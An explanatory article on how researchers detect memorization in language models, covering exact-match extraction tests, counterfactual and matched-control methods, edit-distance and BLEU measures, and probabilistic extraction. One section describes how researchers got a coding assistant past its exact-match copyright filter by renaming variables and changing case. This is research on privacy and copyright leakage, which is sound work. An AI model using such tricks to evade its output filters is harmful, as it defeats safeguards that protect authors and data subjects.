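# Detecting paraphrased and structural memorization in AI models

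## Memorization and the exact-match test

An AI model has memorized a training example when it encodes information about that specific example, beyond what general patterns would predict. Language models memorize some of their training text. Given the right opening words, a model may reproduce a passage from a web page or a book, and researchers have also recovered phone numbers and web addresses from models. Getting a model to output memorized material is called extraction.

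Memorization matters for privacy, and for benchmark scores, because a model that saw the test questions in training may only be recalling the answers. It also matters for copyright. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits against generative AI.

Most measurements count a text as memorized only if the model repeats it exactly. They miss looser forms of copying, such as when a model alters a few words, rewords a passage, reuses a sentence pattern with different words, or writes a program that does the same job as one in its training data.

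### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a comma. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Llama 1, a model family Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000.

*SoK* (Hartmann, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of memorization research, describes how developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes documents, mostly web pages and books, and learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. Developers then fine-tune it to give particular responses to particular prompts, and finally use human ratings to steer its answers. Most research on extraction concerns pretraining.

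For a text of n tokens, the model's probability for the whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that this product rises for the training texts. Ishihara (2023), in *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models*, remarks that this objective can be seen as memorizing the flow of sentences in each training text. The same procedure therefore produces both ordinary learning and memorization, and nothing in the weights labels which is which. Lemley and Cooper stress that the weights, unlike a database, store statistical relationships. For a memorized work, those relationships are strong enough that the model could generate the work.

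Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a decoding rule picks one, and the program appends that token to the prompt and repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and extraction researchers often set k to 40. Always maximizing probability tends to produce unnatural text, which is one reason most deployed systems sample.

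### The test, step by step

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the exact-match test its standard form. It defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model outputs *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data include "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

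In the version that most researchers now run, the test goes like this:

1. Take a 100-token passage from the training data and split it in half. The first 50 tokens are the prefix, the last 50 the suffix.
2. Prompt the model with the prefix alone.
3. Decode greedily for 50 tokens.
4. Compare the output with the suffix. If all 50 tokens agree, count the passage as memorized. If any token differs, even by an extra space or a missing comma, do not.

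Repeating this over many passages gives a memorization rate. Papers also call the procedure "discoverable extraction", and what it finds "verbatim memorization".

The exact-match test conventionally uses 50 tokens because a model can often guess a short ending without having seen the text. In the data that Carlini and colleagues used, 50 tokens averaged 127 characters, or about 25 words, which is longer than a typical English sentence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 2 32B, an open model, reproduced unseen ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages about a quarter as often as endings from its training data.

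The exact-match test became standard mainly because it takes less computing than the alternatives. Under a more principled definition, counterfactual memorization, a model has memorized an example if it reproduces the example and a model trained without it does not. Measuring that directly can require training hundreds or thousands of models. Another measure, called exposure, requires thousands of generations per sequence and works only for specially crafted examples. The exact-match test requires one short generation per passage. Even so, Carlini and colleagues estimated that checking an entire 800-gigabyte training set would take more than 30 years on a single graphics processor, so they tested samples of roughly 50,000 sequences, which took a few hours.

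The exact-match test also leaves little room for judgment, so two laboratories that run it on the same model and passages should get the same answer. Counting near-misses requires a similarity threshold, which can be chosen quite informally. Ishihara describes one influential cut-off, 0.75 on a word-overlap score, that its inventors picked by looking through examples. The exact-match test still requires some choices, especially the length of the prefix, which turned out to matter a good deal.

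### What the test found

Before 2022, estimates of how much training data models memorize were tiny. Researchers searching the outputs of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had identified about 600 memorized examples by hand, which meant the model had memorized at least 0.00000015% of its training data. Carlini and colleagues had access to the full training set of a different model family, GPT-Neo, and could prompt the models with the training text itself. They estimated that the family's six-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1% of its training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called The Pile.

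They also measured what affects the rate, using a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated passages. The percentages that follow therefore show trends, not the share of all training data that is memorized.

- A tenfold increase in model size raised the memorized fraction by 19 percentage points.
- Passages that occurred more often in the training data were more likely to come out verbatim.
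- Longer prompts uncovered more. The largest model completed 33% of the sampled passages exactly when it had 50 tokens of context, and 65% when it had 450.

To check whether larger models are simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and its successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. Most of the matches the test found in GPT-Neo were therefore memorized.

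The trends held across other model families better than the amounts of memorization did. Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated collection that overlaps with The Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller fraction of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful curation or a slight shift in the data explained the gap.

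Developers then applied the test to their own models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) used the 50-and-50 split and found much lower memorization rates than in Google's earlier models. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a small model trained with differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one sequence. Google tested the model on about a million training samples and detected no memorization, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some.

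All these rates are lower bounds, and rewording explains only part of the shortfall. Greedy decoding picks the top-ranked token at each step. If the training text has the second-ranked token at even one of fifty positions, the greedy output fails the exact-match test, however probable the true passage is overall. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) show this in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, using a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and a version of Llama 1. The greedy continuation differs slightly from the book, but under top-40 sampling the same model produces the book's exact wording with probability 0.1431, or about once in seven attempts. That is very high for a passage of this length, since the tokens of a 50-token suffix must average a probability of about 0.87 each for the whole suffix to reach even one in a thousand.

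Carlini and colleagues concluded that the choice of decoding method made little difference. But they compared greedy decoding only with beam search, a deterministic method that looks for the most probable sequence overall, and did not test sampling. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), however, cites a study in which randomized decoding nearly doubled the risk of leakage.

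The exact-match comparison also misses some memorized text. Among passages that occur about 100 times in The Pile, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data. In the additional cases, the model had copied a different continuation of the same opening. Some passages that occur thousands of times failed the test only because the output differed in characters that did not affect the meaning.

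### Five outputs from one training text

An invented example shows what else an exact comparison lets through. Suppose that the training data contain this entry from a harbour log, split into a prefix and a 25-word suffix:

*Prefix:* On 3 March 1911 the harbour master at Port Ellery wrote:

*Suffix:* The ferry Marigold struck the north pier at dawn, and her captain, Owen Pritchard, carried the ship's cat ashore before he sent for a doctor.

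A tester prompts five models with the prefix and gets five different outputs.

| Relation to the training text | Output | Exact-match test |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | The ferry Marigold struck the north pier at dawn, and her captain, Owen Pritchard, carried the ship's cat ashore before he sent for a doctor. | Caught |
| Two words changed | The ferry Marigold hit the north pier at dawn, and her captain, Owen Pritchard, carried the ship's cat ashore before he called for a doctor. | Missed |
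| Paraphrased | At first light the Marigold ran into the northern pier. Captain Pritchard, first name Owen, brought the cat to land and only then asked for medical help. | Missed |
| Same sentence frame, new details | The tug Celandine struck the south quay at noon, and her mate, Idris Vaughan, carried the ship's parrot ashore before he sent for a priest. | Missed |
| Only the underlying fact | The captain of the Marigold was Owen Pritchard. | Missed |

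Near-verbatim memorization reproduces a training text with a few edits, such as "hit" for "struck". Paraphrase memorization reproduces the content of a training text in different words, as in the version that begins "At first light". Template memorization reproduces the fixed part of a training example while other parts vary, as when a ferry and a cat become a tug and a parrot. Idea memorization reproduces specific information that was in a training text but not in the prompt, in condensed or reworked form, such as the captain's name. In functional memorization, the model writes a code function that behaves like one in its training data but has different text.

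The exact-match test alone can mislead anyone trying to reduce memorization, because it misses looser copying. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) applied a suppression technique to Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. At a weak setting, exact reproduction fell, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning to the training text without repeating it rose from 30.7% to 35.6%.

Looser tests make it harder to tell whether a match comes from memorization, as the harbour log example shows. A model would not produce those 25 words by chance, and swapping two verbs hardly weakens the evidence. The paraphrase still contains a ship's name, a captain's name and an odd detail about a cat, none of which were in the prompt. The sentence about the tug is harder to judge, because a model trained on plenty of shipping news might write something similar even if this log was not in its training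 data. And if newspapers had covered the accident, the captain's name could have come from one of many articles. Hartmann and colleagues note more generally that a correct answer to a factual question does not show whether the model memorized it, reasoned its way to it or hallucinated something that happened to be right.

A looser test misses less memorization but wrongly flags more text. Requiring an exact match produces very few false accusations, at least with long suffixes, but misses four of the five outputs in the table. Accepting any shared fact or sentence pattern catches all five, but also flags many sentences from models that never saw the log. According to Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, researchers in the field generally treat over-claiming memorization as a worse error than missing it, which favours strict tests. That preference suits an expert witness better than a privacy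 officer, for whom missing a phone number is worse than a false alarm. Both can at least measure the false alarms by running the same test on comparable text that the model never saw.

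## Telling memorization apart from predictable text

A model can output a passage from its training data without having memorized it, most simply because the passage was in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues told OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a version of the open model tuned to follow instructions, to repeat texts word for word. The texts were the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and of 3,000 entries that date from after its training. The model copied 70.1% of the training texts and 70.6% of the new ones. A test on only the training texts would show a 70% success rate, which could be mistaken for extraction.

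Some tests that researchers use have the same flaw as "repeat after me." Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) devised a test that automatically searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a target text, and counts the target as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the target. One of their targets was a line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Cooper and colleagues ran a slightly relaxed version of the search on Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, and found a 14-token prompt for this 17-token line.

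They then tried a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, about being allowed to think through the worst possible scenario before having to do something about it. The model cannot have seen this remark, but the search still found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token target. The prompt is mostly gibberish but includes "allowed", "worst", "think" and "possible scenario" from the remark. The Gretzky prompt has no such overlap, and Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but success in this test does not show that it did.

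Some text is predictable even when the prompt doesn't reveal it. A model will continue "I love you. I love you." or a count from 1 to 100 whether or not that exact string was in its training data. After "The murder was committed by", a model may produce "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder. Boilerplate is also predictable. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a genealogy site that puts the same questions about origins and coats of arms on the page for every surname. A model that has seen the page for one surname can complete the page for another.

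### Comparing models: counterfactual memorization

Counterfactual memorization, the comparison with a model trained without the text, is the most direct way to rule out predictability. Vitaly Feldman proposed a measure of this kind in 2020 for models that sort examples into categories, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted it to text. For a training example x, they define

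mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M scores how well that model predicts x. Zhang and colleagues defined M as the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. E is an average over many subsets and training runs. If models trained with the harbour log predict 80% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 35%, the log's counterfactual memorization is 0.45.

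Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any one document is in the training data of roughly 100 of these models and missing from the other 300, so the same models yield a score for every document. A single pair of models would not be enough, because chance differences between two training runs are larger than the effect of one document. Training a separate set of models for each document would take far too much compute.

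Unusual text, such as text in capitals, tables and pages that mix languages, scored highest. News reports about specific events came next, and templated pages scored low. A press release in capitals scored 0.65, while a stock-options article that exists in many versions, differing only in the company and prices, scored 0.036. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). The exact-match test shows the opposite trend, because models reproduce repeated passages verbatim more often.

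The two results are consistent because the model can still learn a text from other copies when one is missing. The measured difference is therefore small. A famous speech on thousands of web pages would score close to zero even if the model could recite all of it. Counterfactual memorization measures how much a model depends on one document, so a low score can mean either that the text is predictable or that the model learned it from somewhere else.

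To avoid training hundreds of models, researchers look for reference models that take less compute to produce. A reference model should be as similar as possible to the model under test but not trained on the examples in question. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, with the data for ten experiments mixed into a single run, and used the original model as the reference for all ten. The experiments altered 1.8% of the training tokens, and the researchers found negligible interference between them.

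An earlier checkpoint of the same model can also serve as a reference. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, and a copy saved before the model reached a document has not trained on it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) cites work by Lesci and colleagues (2024) that estimates memorization from checkpoints. The later copy will also be a better model in general, so a fair estimate has to subtract its improvement on comparable text that neither copy has trained on. The method also needs the saved copies and the order of the training data, which outsiders rarely have. If the model trained on a near-duplicate of the document before the earlier checkpoint was saved, that checkpoint is not a clean reference.

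Reference models have to resemble the model under test closely. Cooper and colleagues point out that the statistics hold only if the tested model could have come from the same training procedure as the reference models, and that even different hardware can break this assumption. With 256 reference models, simple ranking cannot support a false-positive rate below about 0.4%. The best-known method of this type, the likelihood-ratio attack, reaches lower rates by fitting a bell curve to the scores and extrapolating, so the accuracy of its error rate depends on how well the curve fits.

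### Comparing texts: the matched comparison

A matched comparison leaves the model alone and changes the text. The tester scores a suspected training text and many comparable texts that the model never saw, and claims memorization only if the suspect scores higher than nearly all the others. Cooper and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test, using a statistical technique called conformal testing. It works as follows:

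1. Fix the model, the rule for choosing prompts, the decoding method and the score. A natural score is the probability that the model gives to the text after its usual prefix. Also fix α, the highest acceptable false-positive rate.
2. Collect N controls, which are non-members (texts that were not in the training data) chosen in the same way as the candidate.
3. Score the candidate s and all the controls with the same procedure.
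4. Compute the conformal p-value:

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

5. Claim memorization if p(s) ≤ α. Otherwise make no claim.

The same rule can be written as a score threshold. Let K be α(N + 1), rounded down to a whole number. Then p(s) ≤ α exactly when the candidate's score is strictly higher than the K-th highest control score.

For example, with 999 controls and a false-positive rate of 1%, K is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest control score. If four controls score at least as high as the candidate, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and the tester claims memorization. With nine such controls, the p-value is exactly 1%, which is still low enough to claim memorization. A candidate that ties with the tenth-highest control has ten controls at or above it, so its p-value is 1.1%, which is too high.

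The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the candidate was not in the training data and the tester picked it the same way as the controls, its score is one more draw from the same pool, so it is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. Its chance of ranking in the top ten is therefore 10/1,000, whatever the distribution of scores. Ties only lower that chance, because the formula counts them against the candidate.

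With N controls, the p-value can never fall below 1/(N + 1), so a tester with 999 controls cannot work at a false-claim rate of 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999. The 1% rate is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. If the draws are independent, the true rate for a particular set of 999 will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The rate also applies to one candidate at a time, so a tester who runs 10,000 unseen texts through the test at 1% should expect about 100 false claims.

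### What makes a valid control

The argument about ranks depends on exchangeability, which means that if the candidate were unseen, nothing about its score should set it apart from the controls' scores. The controls must match the candidate in source, format, length and anything else that affects how predictable a text is. In their Wikipedia experiment, Cooper and colleagues drew 5,000 candidates from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which were in OLMo 2's training data, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Controls that are harder to predict than the candidates set the threshold too low, which makes the real false-positive rate higher than the stated one.

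Testers cannot always find closely matched text that is absent from the training data. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester has to use other detective fiction, or English prose in general, and report that choice. The harbour log would also be hard to match, since most of the surviving 1911 logs available online may be in the training data too.

The controls must also be true non-members, which rules out near-duplicates of training texts. A model that trained on a passage with one more comma or one word fewer has still seen the content. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a text as a non-member only if no training text lies within a chosen distance of it, for instance a few token edits. Using texts dated after the end of training is not enough, because new pages quote old ones. Among the 5,000 Wikipedia controls, 12 turned out to contain older text,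 and most of these scored near the top, which raised the threshold. At the strictest false-positive rate, about 0.02%, the researchers could certify memorization in 0.44% of candidates with those controls in the pool and 3.06% without them. Contaminated controls therefore make the result more conservative, but they can hide most of the memorization.

Matched comparisons also handle "repeat after me" prompts without a special rule. The controls score as high as the training texts, which raises the threshold, so the tester has no grounds to claim memorization. The same is true of counting sequences and repeated phrases, as long as the controls are equally repetitive.

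### Results on Wikipedia and on books

With greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of the ten-token endings from its training data and 1.84% of those from unseen entries, which is the false-positive rate. A study that tested only training text would have counted all 7.54% as memorization. With 50-token endings, the model reproduced 0.74% of those from the training data and only one of the 5,000 from unseen entries, and that entry contained older text.

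Probabilities give more detail about memorization than verbatim matches do. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a ten-token ending counts as memorized only if the model gives it a probability above 0.95, because the model is also almost certain of many unseen endings of that length. For 50-token endings, the threshold is about 0.000009. After subtracting the expected false positives, Cooper and colleagues could attribute 1.06% of the ten-token endings and 2.64% of the 50-token endings to memorization, even though the model produced the ten-token endings verbatim ten times as often.

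For books, the researchers paired four titles from Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors. They removed quotations of older work from the later books, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" that recur in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, then scored every 50-token stretch of each book with the 70-billion-parameter model. Overlapping stretches of one book are not independent, so this version of the comparison has no false-positive rate. The threshold is the highest score in the later book, rounded up to a power of ten.

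| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Threshold | Share of the first book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | One 50-token stretch |

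These thresholds are very small, but a probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens means an average of about 0.38 per token, which ordinary prose that the model has never seen does not reach. A single passage in a single book sets the threshold, but raising it 100,000-fold only lowers the share for *The Da Vinci Code* to 55.6% and the share for *The Hunger Games* to 46.4%.

Most of this memorized text would never appear in practice. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with probability 10⁻²¹, and at a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, a user could expect to get 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that clears the threshold and comes out within a realistic number of attempts.

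A text that fails the test may still be memorized. The score depends on one way of prompting, and a longer prefix or a different prompt might get the model to produce the text. The test can also miss short texts. A model could have memorized a ten-token Wikipedia ending and give it a probability of 0.9, which is below the 0.95 threshold set using unseen endings. The test limits how often a tester wrongly claims memorization, but it doesn't estimate how much memorized text it misses.

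### Filtering out common phrases with one model

Tiwari and colleagues offer a cheaper filter, which they call prior-aware memorization. It needs no second model and no unseen text. They split a training sequence into a prefix p and a suffix s, and start from Bayes' rule:

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

A suffix s can be likely after its prefix p because it is common in general, which makes P(s) large, or because it belongs with this prefix in particular, which makes P(s | p) / P(s) large. Their definition counts only the second case as memorization, so it requires P(s | p) to exceed a threshold m and P(s | p) / P(s) to exceed a threshold n. They estimate P(s) by averaging the suffix's probability after 5,000 random prefixes from the training data. The name in "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" is only 3 times as likely after its own prefix as after a random one, while the name in "misguided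 members of the Autonomie Club" is 3,358 times as likely.

In the largest Llama 1 and OPT models tested, 55–90% of the sequences that a plain probability test would classify as memorized failed the new criterion. The 90% figure is for four-token names of people, places and organizations, many of them famous. This agrees with the Wikipedia results, where short matches were weak evidence. More surprisingly, about 40% of the 100-token sequences in a public extraction challenge also failed, although each occurs only once in the training data.

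A passage that a model knows by heart from many sources can fail the criterion too, because heavy exposure raises P(s) as well as P(s | p). The 55–90% is therefore not the share of past memorization claims that were false. Tiwari and colleagues set n from a handful of easily predicted examples for each model, and acknowledge that this gives no fixed false-positive rate. They compared the metric with counterfactual memorization on 50 sequences and a small model and found a correlation of 0.71, which is enough to rank texts but not to replace the retraining experiment. The metric is most useful for sorting a long list of suspected leaks, where common names such as "United States of America" would otherwise rank above rare ones.

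### Can a model complete text it never saw?

Liu and colleagues raised a more basic objection. If a model can reproduce a long text that was not in its training data, reproduction is poor evidence that the text was there. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected every document opening where the models, given the first 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. After they deleted those sequences from the data and retrained from scratch, the new models still completed up to 40% of them word for word. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment within their own training run and got 74.4%.

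Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could produce the effect on purpose. They took recent texts that the models could not have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article, and made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each. They replaced tokens at random in some copies and switched the case of letters in others. After fine-tuning on copies with about half the tokens replaced, even a model with half a billion parameters completed the original text exactly. A search for shared runs of tokens would have found no overlap between the copies and the original.

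Cooper and colleagues reply that Liu and colleagues define "never saw" too narrowly. Deleting exact copies leaves near-duplicates in the data, they argue, and a model that learned a text from near-duplicates has memorized it. They add that the failure of one extraction procedure would not discredit a claim supported by another procedure with proper controls.

Liu and colleagues' own results mostly bear this out. They searched the training data for a small random sample of the sequences that survived deletion and found near-duplicates for every one. They report no case in which a model produced a complex text without either close copies in the training data or an obvious pattern to follow. The reply omits their stricter filters, though. The strictest deleted any stretch of training data that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target. That removed about 31% of the data, including most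 near-duplicates, but about 1% of the sequences still survived. Many of the survivors were patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A matched comparison would screen those out, because unseen patterns of the same type would score just as high.

The remaining part of the objection is about which document a model learned from. For example, a plant description may appear with small changes on dozens of gardening sites. If the developer deleted one site's version and retrained the model, it would probably still produce the description, so the counterfactual memorization of that version is close to zero. Yet the description would probably score far higher than plant descriptions the model never saw. Both results are correct. The model has memorized the description, but the owner of one gardening site cannot prove from the output alone that the developer copied that site.

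## Near-verbatim memorization

The smallest change to the exact-match test is to also count outputs as memorized when they differ from the training text in a few places. A tester then needs a way to measure the difference and a limit on how large it can be.

### Measuring small differences

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-token changes needed to turn one text into another. Hamming distance allows only substitutions, so it counts the positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance also allows insertions and deletions.

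Suppose the training text is the headline "ferry struck north pier" and a model writes "old ferry struck pier". If each word is one token, only "pier" is in the same position in both texts, so the Hamming distance is 3. The Levenshtein distance is 2, because inserting "old" and deleting "north" turns the headline into the output. One edit isn't enough, because the texts have the same length, so the edit would have to be a substitution, which would fix only one of the three mismatches.

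For longer texts, a program fills in a table. The entry D[i, j] is the distance between the first i words of the output and the first j words of the training text:

D[i, j] = min( D[i−1, j] + 1, D[i, j−1] + 1, D[i−1, j−1] + c )

Here c is 0 if the i-th output word equals the j-th training word and 1 otherwise. The three options stand for a word that appears only in the output, a word that appears only in the training text, and a pair of aligned words. The first row and first column count up from zero.

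| | (start) | ferry | struck | north | pier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| old | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| ferry | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| struck | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| pier | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom-right entry is the Levenshtein distance, 2. For sequences of equal length, the Levenshtein distance never exceeds the Hamming distance and can be far smaller. If a model drops the first token of a 50-token passage and adds one at the end, the Hamming distance may be 50, but the Levenshtein distance is only 2. Dividing the Levenshtein distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a string similarity between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 for the headline.

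Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, relied mainly on another measure, BLEU, which comes from the evaluation of machine translation. BLEU rewards runs of matching words:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The term pₙ is the share of n-word runs in the output that also occur in the reference text. The factor b lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference and is 1 otherwise.

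In the harbour log entry with "hit" for "struck" and "called" for "sent", 23 of the output's 25 words match. So do 20 of its 24 two-word runs, 17 of its 23 three-word runs and 14 of its 22 four-word runs, which gives a BLEU score of 0.77. A third changed word in the middle of the sentence would lower the score to 0.65, but raise the edit distance only from 2 to 3. BLEU falls quickly because one changed word can break ten runs of one to four words.

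The 0.75 cut-off that Ishihara describes is a BLEU score. Ippolito and colleagues chose it by reading examples, and counted an output as memorized if it scored above 0.75 against the true continuation. One output that scored 0.79 was the "nostalgia" monologue from the television series *Mad Men* with a word missing and some punctuation changed. They judged every output above 0.75 to be an unmistakable copy, along with some below it, but warned that a human judge might not agree in every case. Other researchers use a string similarity of 0.9, which allows five edits in 50 tokens. Neither cut-off comes from a theory of copying, so a tester has to check how often unseen text passes it.

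Ippolito and colleagues repeated the standard extraction experiment on GPT-Neo using the 0.75 rule and found up to twice as many memorized passages as with the exact-match test.

### A filter that blocked exact matches

Ippolito and colleagues asked whether blocking exact copies would stop a model from leaking its training data. At the time, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an optional filter of this kind, which hid a suggestion if about 150 characters matched public code.

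The researchers tested the filter with a famous function from the video game *Quake* that quickly computes an inverse square root. When they gave Copilot the function's original opening lines, it stopped without completing them. When they rewrote the opening with French variable names, Copilot wrote the rest of the function with French names too, and the filter let it through. For some widely copied text, the researchers did not have to change the prompt, because Copilot's output differed from the original in capitals, spacing or small errors and so passed the filter.

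Models of English prose also reproduced memorized text in a new style. The researchers prompted two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, with the first 100 words of well-known documents and scored the next 50 words each model produced. Of 42 open-source licences, the original version continued 23 when the opening was unchanged, 14 when it was in lower case and one when it was in capitals. The later version continued 30, 25 and 13, respectively. An exact-match filter would not recognize a licence in capitals. However, GPT-3's training data were not public and the researchers ran no comparison on unseen documents, so treating these counts as memorization depends on the assumption that such famous texts were in the data.

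GitHub had not published how its filter worked, so the researchers built their own, MemFree, for the GPT-Neo models, whose training data, The Pile, is public. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether it would complete a ten-token run from the training data. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model has to choose another. To make the check fast, the researchers stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes reports a run as present when it is absent but never misses one that is present. They included only runs that occur at least ten times in The Pile, which kept the filter to 1.6 gigabytes, compared with about 800 gigabytes for The Pile itself.

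As intended, MemFree prevented almost all exact completions. The number of test passages that the six-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model completed exactly fell from more than 12,000 to four, all of which were too rare in The Pile to be in the filter.

The outputs also moved further from the training text, but many stayed close. The average BLEU score against the true continuation was still about 0.6, regardless of model size. Most outputs needed fewer than five changed tokens out of 50. When MemFree blocked the next token, the model often chose a near equivalent, such as a misspelling, different spacing or "&" for "and", then continued the passage.

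A filter that blocks ten-token matches can miss near-verbatim copies, because changing every tenth token breaks every such match. In a 50-token continuation, that means five changes, which give a string similarity of 0.9 and a token-level BLEU score of about 0.76. Both scores reach the usual cut-offs for a copy.

Checking for shorter runs would catch more copying but would also block more ordinary language. Even at ten tokens, MemFree blocks long names such as "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974". In a benchmark of summaries of US legislation, 88.6% of the reference summaries contained at least one blocked run, in some cases because of Bloom filter errors. Ippolito and colleagues concluded that nobody can list in advance all the styles in which a model might repeat a text.

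### From one output to a probability

Ippolito and colleagues judged a single output for each prompt. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) instead asked how many attempts it would take to extract a passage. Let p_z be the probability that a model, under a given sampling rule, continues the prefix of passage z with its exact suffix. To compute p_z, a program feeds the model the real text once and multiplies the probabilities of the suffix tokens, so the model doesn't need to generate any text.

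The chance of at least one exact copy in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ. To make that chance at least p, a user needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

For the *Gatsby* passage, where p_z is 0.1431, 15 attempts give a 90% chance of producing the exact text at least once. Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n attempts produce it with probability at least p. The exact-match test under greedy decoding is the special case where n and p are both 1.

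They applied the measure to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of The Pile, using top-40 sampling. For Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails, while sampling without a limit on attempts could extract 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Chance does not explain the difference, because with 500,000 attempts and a required probability of 90%, the smaller model's rate was 4.4% for the training emails and 0.3% for emails from another collection that it had not trained on.

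Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If a passage counts as extracted only when it has at least an even chance of appearing, Pythia 2.8B needs more than 17 attempts per passage to reach the greedy rate. Someone who asks once will therefore see less training text than the greedy rate suggests, though thousands of attempts can produce much more. The two measures can rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower rate under the probabilistic measure at the same probability threshold, for any number of attempts.

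Hayes and colleagues also defined a tolerant version that accepts any output within distance ε of the true suffix. They suggested estimating it from samples, but their experiments covered only exact matches.

### Why the tolerant version is hard to compute

Cooper and colleagues, in the paper that contains the *Gatsby* passage, took up the tolerant version. They define the near-verbatim extraction risk of a passage as the total probability of all acceptable outputs:

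p(z, ε) = Σ Pr(v | prefix), summed over every v with dist(v, suffix) ≤ ε

The probabilities can be added because each attempt produces only one output. When ε = 0, the sum has only one term, the probability of the exact text.

With larger ε, the number of terms explodes. With Llama 1's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each position in a 50-token suffix has 31,999 possible substitutes. Allowing up to two substitutions gives

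1 + 50 × 31,999 + 1,225 × 31,999² ≈ 1.25 × 10¹²

variants, where 1,225 is the number of ways to choose two positions out of 50. At a million variants a second, a program would need two weeks for one passage. Five substitutions, the limit that Cooper and colleagues use in most of their experiments, give about 7 × 10²⁸ variants, and insertions and deletions add more.

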